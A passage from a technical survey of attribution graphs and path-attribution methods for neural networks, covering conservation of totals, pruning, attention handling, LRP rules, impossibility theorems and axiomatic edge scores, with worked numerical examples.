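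For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph contains three main routes, one for each word that supplies a letter. For example, features for "Digital" feed features that promote a word starting with D, which in turn feed the output "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention weights, which are held fixed in the graph.

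Error nodes make the totals exact, but they have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example, the model refused a prompt that used scrambled letters to ask for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace what had led to the refusal, although all the sums were correct.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates these graphs for popular open models. A group from five organizations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, has since published replications and extensions.

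### Adding up the paths with a matrix

The edges give only direct effects. To include a node's influence on the output through other nodes, Ameisen and colleagues use the series $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$, which equals $(I - A)^{-1} - I$. Edelman and colleagues used the same series for their path sums, with different entries in $A$.

Take a graph with an embedding $e$, a feature $f$ and an output $o$. The embedding contributes 2 to the feature. The feature contributes 3 to the output and the embedding contributes −1 directly, so the output is 2. Dividing each edge by the value of the node it enters gives signed shares. With the nodes in the order $e, f, o$,

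$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right entries are −0.5 for the direct path and 1.5 for the path through the feature. They add up to 1, so the embedding accounts for the whole output. In units of the output, the two paths contribute −1 and 3.

Ameisen and colleagues do not use signed shares for pruning. They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then scale the edges into each node to add up to one. (They mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative.) In the example, the edges into the output become 0.25 and 0.75:

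$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total is still 1, but it now results from the scaling and doesn't measure how much of the output the paths explain. The direct path now has a quarter of the influence, even though it lowers the output. We can think of the new entries as probabilities for a walk that starts at the output and moves backwards along the edges. Every walk ends at an embedding or an error node, so the influences of these nodes add up to 1 in any graph.

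Absolute values keep the shares stable when contributions nearly cancel. If the direct contribution were −2.9, the output would be 0.1 and the signed shares would be 30 and −29, so small changes in either contribution would change the shares greatly. With absolute values, the shares are 0.51 and 0.49, and both of the large opposing effects stay in the graph.

The walk gives a useful measure of the errors, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. It is the share of influence that starts at embeddings instead of error nodes. The score was 0.61 in a representative graph with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with one transcoder per layer.

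By default, pruning keeps the nodes with about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges with about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The surviving edges keep their original signed weights, but a feature's remaining inputs no longer have to add up to its value. The ranking still identifies features that matter in the model, since on 20 prompts the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was ablated.

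The nodes can also be generated tokens rather than parts of the network. Work from December 2025 adds up paths over these tokens, so a word in the question can get credit for an answer it affected through an earlier step of the model's written reasoning.

### When attention makes the choice

Ameisen and colleagues give examples in which fixed attention makes their graphs almost useless. In one, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the output to the earlier "Sally". But the model selected that name because it had followed "Aunt" before, and this selection happens in the attention weights. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B for the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model determined that 1945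 was correct.

A separate analysis can recover some of this. The query and the key are both sums over features, so a raw attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the word that attends and one from the word it attends to. Ge and colleagues applied this analysis to GPT-2 Small completing a second "Web" in a text that already contained "WebM". The strongest pairs combined a feature for "Web" at the current word with a feature at the earlier "M" that indicates "Web" came before it. The researchers then traced the feature at "M" back to a head that attends to the previous word.

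This explains the attention score, but it produces a second graph whose contributions don't add to those of the first. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of features, so 100 active features at each of the two words give 10,000 pairs per head.

### Measured leaks in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied attribution graphs to image generation and measured how well the totals hold in practice. Its main model, FLUX.1[schnell], is a transformer that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. It processes the prompt and the image in two streams, which exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one position and one step.

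Let $h$ be the feature's value before its ReLU, and let $b$ contain everything that doesn't depend on the input or on the errors, such as biases. With fixed attention and normalization,

$$h - b = \sum_{s} A_{s \to h},$$

where $s$ runs over all earlier features, error nodes and inputs. The identity is exact as long as the graph contains every edge. But a program can't store all of them, so Mazur and colleagues drop contributions smaller than 0.001.

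They checked 86 graphs. Before pruning, the sum differed from $h - b$ by an average of 7.9% for features in the image stream and 5.1% for those in the text stream. After pruning, the average gaps were 12.4% and 9.1%. The largest gaps were around 30%, even before pruning.

The gap before pruning comes almost entirely from the thresholds. For image features, its median size was 3.1, which would take at least 3,100 contributions of less than 0.001 to produce. The model's 16-bit number format adds only minor rounding errors. When Mazur and colleagues recalculated four graphs with 32-bit numbers, the gap changed by at most 0.35 percentage points.

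The identity also allows them to report how much of each feature the graph explains:

| Average share of $h - b$ | Text features | Image features |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Inputs | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Lost to thresholds | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Lost to pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

These shares have signs, so positive and negative gaps cancel across graphs. The thresholds therefore seem to reduce the values of text features by only 0.7% here, although the average size of the gap is 5.1%. For image features, less than half of the value comes from features that a researcher could interpret. Reporting only the total would hide this, because error nodes count towards it like any other source.

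The percentage gap can also be misleading. It averaged 60.6% before pruning in a second image generator, SD3.5-medium, but features in that model have much smaller values, so a similar or even smaller absolute loss is a larger fraction of $h - b$.

### UNPACK

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, try to include the attention scores in the same path sum. Their method, UNPACK, needs no transcoder and no derivatives. It starts from the observation that attention heads and MLPs both compute a weighted sum of the form $\phi(S)\,U$:

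| | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | the words it reads from | its neurons |
| Scores $S$ | matches between query and keys | inputs to the neurons |
| Weights $\phi(S)$ | attention weights | neuron activations |
| Vectors $U$ | values | the vector each neuron writes |

The weights stay at their observed values. UNPACK gives every component an initial credit equal to how much its output directly raises the score of the chosen word. It then passes this credit backwards in two stages.

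The first stage divides a component's credit $I$ among its entries:

$$I_i = I\,\frac{\phi(S)_i\,\langle U_i, d\rangle}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k\,\langle U_k, d\rangle}.$$

At the output, $d$ is the direction that raises the chosen word's score. Further back, it is the direction of the component's output. If a head has a credit of 9 and two words supply 2 and 1 units of its output in that direction, the words get credits of 6 and 3.

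The second stage divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that contributed to that entry. For a neuron, the credit goes to the components that contributed to its input. For a word in an attention head, one third goes to the components that produced the query, one third to those that produced the key and one third to those that produced the value. The word with a credit of 6 passes back 2 by each route. The query route continues at the word that attends, and the key and value routes continue at the word it attends to. The stages repeat until all paths reach the embeddings.

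This lets UNPACK credit the words that led a head to attend where it did. The equal thirds are a convention, since any three weights that add up to one would also preserve the total. Giving all the weight to the value would bring back the fixed-attention graph.

UNPACK doesn't fully preserve the total in any case. Like the ε-rule of LRP, it would produce huge shares when contributions nearly cancel. Chen and colleagues therefore set a floor for the size of the denominator. For contributions $r_i$, it is

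$$\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\; \beta \sum_i |r_i|\Big), \qquad \beta = 0.8,$$

with the sign of the ordinary sum. For contributions of 101 and −100, the ordinary sum is 1 but the floor is 160.8. The shares become 0.628 and −0.622, and more than 99% of the credit disappears. A division loses nothing only if the contributions of one sign are at most a ninth of those of the other.

Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ on 15 short texts, using the same kind of removal test as for AttnLRP. They counted how often removing the words ranked most important first harmed the prediction more than removing the least important first. Without a floor, every division preserves the total, and the ranking passed this test on 53% of the texts, about as often as a random order. With each $\beta$ they tried from 0.2 to 2, it passed on all of them, even though every division at $\beta = 2$ loses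 at least half of the credit. The test is small, but the difference is large, and this method's rankings were useless when it preserved the total exactly.

In a larger version of the test, on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, UNPACK's ranking scored 0.085, AttnLRP's 0.066 and Information Flow Routes' 0.084. Information Flow Routes gives each input word the same credit whichever next word is being explained, so a good score on this test is little evidence that a method's credit is specific to the prediction.

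Chen and colleagues also use ablation to test the interaction scores they compute for each pair of components before dividing any credit. For attention, the score measures how much the earlier component varies the later head's raw scores from word to word. For an MLP, it measures the size of the earlier component's contribution to the neurons' inputs. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they removed a component's output from the input of either all later attention blocks or all later MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlations between the interaction scores and the effects of removal were 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These results support the scores as measures of connection strength, but they do not test the path credits, which also depend on the floor and the equal thirds.

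### Known circuits and the first layer

The evidence for UNPACK's paths comes from a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model predicts "Alice", the name that occurs only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit in 2023 with path patching, a form of patching that changes a single connection. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that repetition, and the induction heads rely on previous-token heads.

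For each of these connections, Chen and colleagues started from the receiving heads and, for 100 prompts, ranked all earlier attention heads by credit in the relevant branch.

| Receiving heads | Branch | Known source | Found | Median rank without layer 0 | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | query | S-inhibition | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition | value | duplicate-token | 95% | 1 | 1 |
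| S-inhibition | value | induction | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Induction | key | previous-token | 98% | 3 | 7 |

The share of cases in which the source appeared is based on the ranking that excludes layer 0. The results also differ by branch. In the name movers' key branch, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 and appeared in 48% of cases. A single score per head could not show this difference.

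Heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, get a lot of credit everywhere. To test whether this credit is related to the task, Chen and colleagues used control prompts in which no name repeats. One duplicate-token head in layer 3 received 4.4% of the credit passed back from the S-inhibition heads on the original prompts and 0.2% on the controls. The share for a layer-0 head barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.4%. They conclude that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing to every prediction whether or not the task is present.

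This is a sensible warning against reading high credit as importance for a task. But steady credit does not show that a component is irrelevant either. Two of the layer-0 heads are duplicate-token heads in the known circuit, and they also kept most or all of their credit on the controls. Some layer-1 heads outside the circuit kept theirs too, so the pattern is not limited to layer 0.

The results were similar for a second circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. With layer 0 excluded, the best-placed member of each known group of sources ranked in the top four. With layer 0 included, most of these ranks fell to about 10. This task has no matching control prompt, so the researchers could not separate credit that depends on the task from credit that is always there.

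### Content and control

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) make the division between a gate and what passes through it adjustable. They distinguish content pathways, which carry information, from control pathways, which determine how much of it gets through. In attention, the values are content and the queries and keys are control. Many current MLPs multiply two sets of numbers, one as content and the other as a gate.

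The method starts with the vector that raises the score of the chosen word and carries it backwards through both the content and control pathways, with weights that add up to one. By default, each gets half. If we treat $b$ as the gate in the running example and give content a weight of $\mu$, the path through $a$ contributes $12\mu$, the path through $b$ contributes $8(1 - \mu)$, and the constant in $b$ contributes $4(1 - \mu)$. Setting $\mu = 1$ fixes the gate, and $\mu = \tfrac12$ gives the equal split of LRP. With the direct path's 2, the total is 14 for every $\mu$.

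Since the total can't determine the weights, Jantsch and colleagues compared different weights by experiment. Giving content 50–70% of the weight worked best for ranking words, but about 20% worked best for ranking attention heads and neurons. They chose 50% as a compromise, so the method's path scores partly depend on that choice.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing the highest-ranked words or components, and separately by keeping only those. The score is the average probability of the right answer when only the highest-ranked ones are kept, minus the average when they are removed, as a percentage of the intact model's probability.

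| Test | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Words, factual statements | 28.1 | 19.6 |
| Words, questions about a text | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Words, film reviews | 30.2 | 11.9 |
| Components, factual statements | 123.5 | 92.8 |
| Components, repeated names | 86.9 | 92.9 |

The lead on film reviews is impressive because the evidence there is spread over many words. The results for components are harder to interpret. On repeated names, simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activation did better. On factual statements, a score above 100 means the reduced model was more confident of the right answer than the intact one. As in the BERT ablation test, the selection favours components that support the answer, which can inflate the score.

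The method is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many components it scores. On the questions about a text, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for patching each component. For 1,024 attention heads on the repeated-names task, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the effects of patching. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because the order of the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect was mostly noise.

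Jantsch and colleagues do not require conservation, and their treatment of the softmax, which they take from AttnLRP, breaks it. They measured a loss of about 2.3% per layer and call it small, but it would add up to about 74% over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This matches their measurement at the input, where the gap between the summed scores and the target averaged 0.73 on a normalized scale. For derivative times input, the gap was 1.01, as we would expect if normalization had reduced the total to almost nothing. Their method lost most of the total but still ranked words better than its competitors.

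## What a conserved total leaves undetermined

As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 in the running example, the output rises by 14, and the three paths contribute 8, 4 and 2. Conservation requires only that the three numbers add up to 14, so we can choose any two freely and the total determines the third. An equal split would also add up to 14, as would assigning all 14 to one path or scoring the paths 1,000, −1,000 and 14.

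Conservation gives one equation for the contributions of $P$ paths, so $P - 1$ of them remain free. For "the boys behind the tree" in the LSTM, that is 6,945 free values. Requiring conservation for every sentence and every network doesn't determine the rule for dividing the total either, because an equal split would always satisfy it.

The chain rule's split follows from a stricter requirement on each node. Give every edge into a node $v$ a number $D_j$, and require that for every small change in the node's direct inputs,

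$$\Delta v \approx \sum_j D_j\,\Delta u_j.$$

When only $u_1$ changes, $D_1$ must be the derivative of $v$ with respect to $u_1$, and the same argument determines the other $D_j$. But one large change from a baseline gives only one equation per node, which many choices of $D_j$ satisfy. Rules for products can therefore divide the interaction in different ways and all conserve the total.

### Balanced flow at every node

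Besides a correct total, we could require the scores of the edges into each intermediate node to have the same sum as the scores of the edges out of it, but this still wouldn't determine the path scores. Suppose that paths from $x$ go through $a$ or $b$ to a node $m$, then through $c$ or $d$ to the output. The edges from $a$ and $b$ to $m$ have scores of 6 and 4, and the edges from $m$ to $c$ and $d$ have scores of 7 and 3. If the path through $a$ and $c$ has a score of $t$, the paths through $a$ and $d$, $b$ and $c$, and $b$ and $d$ must have scores of $6 - t$, $7 - t$ and $t - 3$, respectively, but $t$ can be any number.

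Both of the following cases can occur in a real network if $m$ is a vector with two entries, where $a$ supplies the first entry and $b$ the second.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $c$ | 6 | 3 |
| $a$, then $d$ | 0 | 3 |
| $b$, then $c$ | 1 | 4 |
| $b$, then $d$ | 3 | 0 |

In Network 1, $c$ uses all of the first entry and a quarter of the second. In Network 2, it uses half of the first and all of the second. A diagram of the edge scores looks the same for both. Following the strongest edges leads to the path through $a$ and $c$ in both networks, but in Network 2 the strongest path goes through $b$ and $c$.

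If $m$ is a single number and we use the derivatives at one input, then $t$ must be $6 \times 7 / 10 = 4.2$, because each path's influence is a product. Averaging along the integration line removes this constraint, since the edges before and after $m$ can have large derivatives at different points on the line.

Larger graphs leave much more undetermined. In a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges, all of them on paths from $x$ to $y$, the edge scores give $E - V + 2$ independent equations for the path scores. Twenty copies of the running example joined end to end have 61 nodes and 100 edges, so there are 41 equations for about 3.5 billion path scores.

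### Redrawing the graph

The path scores also depend on how the network computes its function. The running example, $2x(x+1) + x$, can be rewritten as $x(2x+3)$. One path then leads from $x$ straight to the product, and another goes through $2x+3$. Their influences are $2x+3$ and $2x$, which average 5 and 2 on the line from 0 to 2. Multiplying these averages by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives contributions of 10 and 4.

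| Form of the network | Path contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $2x(x+1) + x$ | 8, 4, 2 | 14 |
| $x(2x+3)$ | 10, 4 | 14 |
| $(x+5)(2x-7) + 35$ | −10, 24 | 14 |

All three forms have the same output for every $x$. In the last form, the path through $x+5$ contributes negatively, although the output never falls as $x$ rises from 0 to 2.

Path scores can reasonably differ here because path attribution is meant to describe the computation, and the three networks compute their output differently. A trained network also comes with its own operations, which nobody can rewrite at will. But the analyst or programmer does make some of the choices, such as how finely to divide a vector into nodes or in which order to multiply three matrices.

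The chain rule limits the effect of these choices in two ways. Hiding a node only adds up the scores of the paths through it, and no redrawing changes the total for an input. Secant slopes lack the second protection. For example, the networks

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

always have equal outputs. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Both pairs add up to the output, 1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues used an example of this kind as an argument against DeepLIFT and LRP.

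### Cancelling branches

Adding two branches to the running example, one computing $1000x$ and the other $-1000x$, doesn't change the output for any $x$, but at $x = 2$ the list of contributions becomes 8, 4, 2, 2000 and −2000. A search for the strongest paths would return the two new ones first. Each score is correct in the sense that cutting that branch alone would change the output by 2000, but the two branches together have no effect.

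Percentages are especially sensitive to such pairs. The table shows three ways to express the share of the path through $a$.

| Contribution of 8 as a share of | Without the pair | With the pair |
|---|---|---|
| the net total | 57% | 57% |
| all positive contributions | 57% | 0.4% |
| all absolute contributions | 57% | 0.2% |

The share of the net total is stable for this path, but it comes to more than 14,000% for the new positive branch.

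Lu and colleagues measured the primary path's share of the sum of all positive contributions. If an analyst draws another part of the graph in more detail, a contribution of zero may split into 2,000 and −2,000. Added detail can raise the sum in this way but never lower it, so the share of a path elsewhere in the graph can only fall or stay the same. The small shares in the LSTM therefore partly reflect how much detail the graph shows, and shares from graphs with different levels of detail are not comparable.

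Merging paths carries the opposite risk. In the image generator studied by Mazur and colleagues, graphs for image features have a median of 10,356 nodes, because each earlier feature appears separately at every position in the image. They sum each feature's scores over positions, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and preserves the total exactly, but they warn that this can hide contributions that cancel between positions.

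Scores of opposite sign also cancel when they are averaged over many inputs. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post on measuring how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, therefore recommends the root mean square of the scores. For scores of 3 and −3, the mean is 0 and the root mean square is 3. However, scores averaged this way no longer satisfy completeness.

### Rules with only positive scores

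The αβ-rule of LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ produces no negative scores, so scores cannot cancel, and it still preserves the total from layer to layer. However, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that its explanations of deep image classifiers hardly depend on the last layers, which decide between the classes.

A small example shows why. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and each passes three quarters of its relevance to one neuron in the layer below and a quarter to the other:

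$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If all the relevance starts on the first output neuron, the split after one layer is (0.75, 0.25), and if it starts on the second, the split is (0.25, 0.75). After five layers the splits are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after ten they agree to within 0.001. The total is 1 throughout, but by then the explanation barely depends on which output we chose to explain.

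Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of matrices grows, provided that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector, so the layers near the output can only change the scale or sign of the final map.

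The experiments used 200 photographs and two large classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. The similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, stayed close to 1 for the affected methods even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized. Another test explained the score of a random class instead of the correct one. The index was again very close to 1 for the affected methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. In a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule produced almost the same map for both animals.

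Allowing some negative relevance does not always prevent the problem, which also occurred with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. Among the modified backward rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided it. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative scores influence each other, and it failed too when they removed this mixing. The basic LRP rule also avoided the problem, but in these networks it equals the derivative times the input.

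Some of the affected methods, such as guided backpropagation, don't conserve a total, so conservation is not the cause of the failure. But conservation didn't reveal the failure in the rules that do conserve one. The experiments covered only convolutional networks, and the theorem doesn't apply to every architecture.

### An impossibility theorem for input scores

Even a correct total for an input can be a poor guide to what the model would do if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees the score of one feature and wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the actual input, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Their theorem has four conditions:

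- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline distribution.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The feature can take values beyond the neighbourhood the user asks about, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the part of this wider range outside the neighbourhood.
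- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each hypothesis, it contains every model that behaves as specified inside the neighbourhood, depending there only on this feature, and is continuous with two linear pieces outside.

Under these conditions, no test that uses only the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing across every model in the class. In hypothesis-testing terms, specificity is at most one minus sensitivity, which a coin flip achieves. ReLU networks are a rich enough class whenever the two hypotheses are piecewise linear, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

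The proof constructs models that differ near the input but have the same score. For a model with one feature, completeness alone makes the score equal to the change in output from the baseline to the input, regardless of how the function behaves in between. Linearity extends this to models with many features.

The theorem concerns input scores, but path contributions can fail in the same way. Let $x$ go from 0 to 1 in these two networks:

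| | $3x - 2x$ | $3x - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path contributions | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Score of $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| Path influences at $x = 1$ | 3, −2 | 3, −4 |
| Derivative at $x = 1$ | 1 | −1 |

Raising $x$ above 1 increases one network's output and decreases the other's, but their path contributions are identical. The path influences at the end point distinguish the two networks.

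This agrees with an exception that Bilodeau and colleagues prove to their own theorem. The ordinary derivative reliably shows whether a model responds to a feature, as long as the changes are small enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to models known to be linear.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but the scores are also often wrong in more typical cases. For the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under certain baselines the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time at $x = 1$. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for deciding whether the output was sensitive to it. Derivatives and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but were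 no better than guessing on images.

A contribution measures how much of the change from the baseline came through an input or path. Using it to predict the effect of a further change is a mistake, but these results don't show that contributions are wrong.

### Axioms that narrow the choice

One way to address non-uniqueness is to add requirements until only one method remains. For input scores, this approach starts from a theorem Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing a project's cost among its users. If a method satisfies completeness and linearity and charges nothing to users who don't affect the cost, then it must add up derivatives along a curve from zero demand to the actual demand, or average over several such curves. Each curve must be monotone, meaning that no user's demand decreases along it.

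Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) pointed out that its conditions don't hold there. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises, that cost functions have continuous derivatives, and that no share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so negative scores must be allowed, but then curves that double back also satisfy the axioms. To rule them out, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom that no score may be negative if moving any input from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the output.

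This still leaves a family of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change and gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

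Lundstrom later showed that two further axioms rule out every monotone curve except the straight line. The first requires equal scores for inputs that play identical roles and have identical values, and the second requires that scores stay the same when units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Apollo Research argues for a different axiom for the hidden layers of a network, where the choice of coordinates is often arbitrary. If we rotate the coordinates so that the activation vector lies along one axis, that axis should get the whole score, because the other coordinates are zero. On the straight line from zero to the vector, the other coordinates never change and so get no score. Any other monotone curve leaves the line, and for some function it gives a score to a coordinate that ends at zero. The axiom doesn't determine the baseline, and Apollo Research reports no principled way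 to choose one. One commenter on the post rejected completeness itself, doubting that any sensible method could satisfy it.

These axioms all concern the scores of inputs or of the entries of one layer. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, extend the Shapley value to the edges of a graph. The scores in every set of edges that separates the inputs from the output must add up to the total change, and an edge must have the same score in every such set it belongs to. Otherwise, they argue, drawing part of the model in more detail would change the credit further upstream. Together with linearity and zero credit for edges that never matter, these two requirements give a unique set of edge scores.

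To score an edge, they measure how the output changes when the edge switches from transmitting the baseline value to transmitting its source's actual value, then average this change over the possible orders of switching edges on. The averaging matters when routes are redundant. Suppose the output is 1 when either $A$ or $B$ is 1, and both are 1. Cutting either edge alone changes nothing, but when the edges are switched on in sequence, the first one changes the output from 0 to 1. Each edge comes first in half the orders, so each scores ½.

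*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, uses the same example to show a similar problem with choosing explanations by their outputs. When $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, keeping either one alone reproduces the output for every input, and preferring small explanations doesn't help choose between them.

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, derive unique edge scores from a somewhat different list of axioms: balance at every node, no score for redundant edges, equal scores for equivalent edges, and linearity. Their example is

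$$X_3 = 5X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_5 = X_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_3 + 2X_4 + 2X_5.$$

When $X_1$ and $X_2$ go from 0 to 1, $Y$ rises by 10. The method first divides this into 6 for $X_1$ and 4 for $X_2$. It then calculates how much credit $X_1$ would have had if its edge to $X_3$ had not passed on the change. This is 1, so the edge to $X_3$ gets 5 and the direct edge gets 1. The two edges from $X_2$ get 2 each. Singal and colleagues had not yet found an efficient way to compute the scores for nonlinear models.

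In this example, the edge scores also determine the path scores, because paths never merge and then branch again. Where they do, as at the node $m$ above, unique edge scores still leave $t$ undetermined. Every such uniqueness result also depends on accepting its axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

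### Checking the accounts

Conservation still has more modest uses. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a "sanity check" that a method's accounting is fairly comprehensive. They consider it most clearly desirable when the size of the output matters, not just which class scores highest, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) treats the check as one measurement among several. It reports the average gap between the summed scores and the actual change in output as a measure of numerical error. It separately measures how much the explanations vary across training runs of the model that generates the baselines, since accurate sums don't make the scores stable.

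The total also shows how much a partial explanation omits. Mazur and colleagues limit each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes, so they can't trace every feature back to its sources. They collect the untraced contributions in separate nodes, which keeps the sum nearly intact and makes the omission visible.

If we know that all the influences have the same sign, the remainder also limits how strong any single omitted path can be. In the longer example network, the four strongest paths account for 580 of the total 649. All nine influences are positive, so no omitted path can exceed the remaining 69. With mixed signs, we need the sum of the absolute influences instead, which Du and colleagues compute with a modified backward pass. For influences of 600, −590 and 1, this sum is 1,191. If we keep only the path with 600, the other paths have a combined strength of 591, so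 none can be stronger than that. This method works for derivatives at a single input, but not for averages along the integration line.

### Why an attribution graph does not explain the computation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that even if we settled on one split and computed it without error, the resulting graph would not explain the network. They define a full explanation as an algorithm that we could run in place of the network and that works in essentially the same way. An attribution graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not what function connects them, so we can't compute the output from it without the original model.

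The running example illustrates the difference. Keep $a = 2x$ and $b = x + 1$, but replace $y = ab + x$ with

$$y = 2a + 2b + x - 2.$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output of both networks rises from 0 to 14. They have the same nodes, edges and path contributions (8, 4 and 2), but one multiplies $a$ and $b$ and the other adds them. Their respective outputs are 27 and 21 at $x = 3$, and 2 and 6 at $x = 2$ with $a$ set to zero. We can't determine from the path contributions which of the two networks we have.

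The argument also applies to graphs with fixed gates. Their arithmetic can be done without the model, but only for one text, because the graph doesn't contain the rule that sets the gates.

Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces and used derivatives to draw attribution graphs of how the pieces interact. They acknowledge that derivatives tend to underestimate the effect of removing a node whose influence passes through a saturated softmax, but they still consider the graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows. That assessment is fair, since finding out what the parts do requires knowing which parts are involved.

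Matching the output on every input would not be enough either. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate, made-up piece for each text in the training data, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text exactly. This would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. To exclude such cases, they require that the pieces a text doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Their own decomposition meets this requirement only partly. They searched for the most damaging combinations and measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320.

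## Path contributions compared with interventions

In the running example, the output rises by 14 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, and the path through $a$ contributes 8 of that. Suppose we keep $x$ at 2 but reset what travels along this path to its baseline value, so that $a = 0$. The output becomes $0 \cdot 3 + 2 = 2$, so it falls by 12 rather than by the 8 that the path contributes.

We can also start from the baseline and switch on only this path. Then $a = 4$, everything else keeps its baseline value, and the output rises from 0 to $4 \cdot 1 + 0 = 4$. The table gives both effects for every path, along with the path's average effect over the six possible orders of switching the paths on one at a time.

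| Path | Removed alone | Added alone | Average over all orders | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to a \to y$ | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
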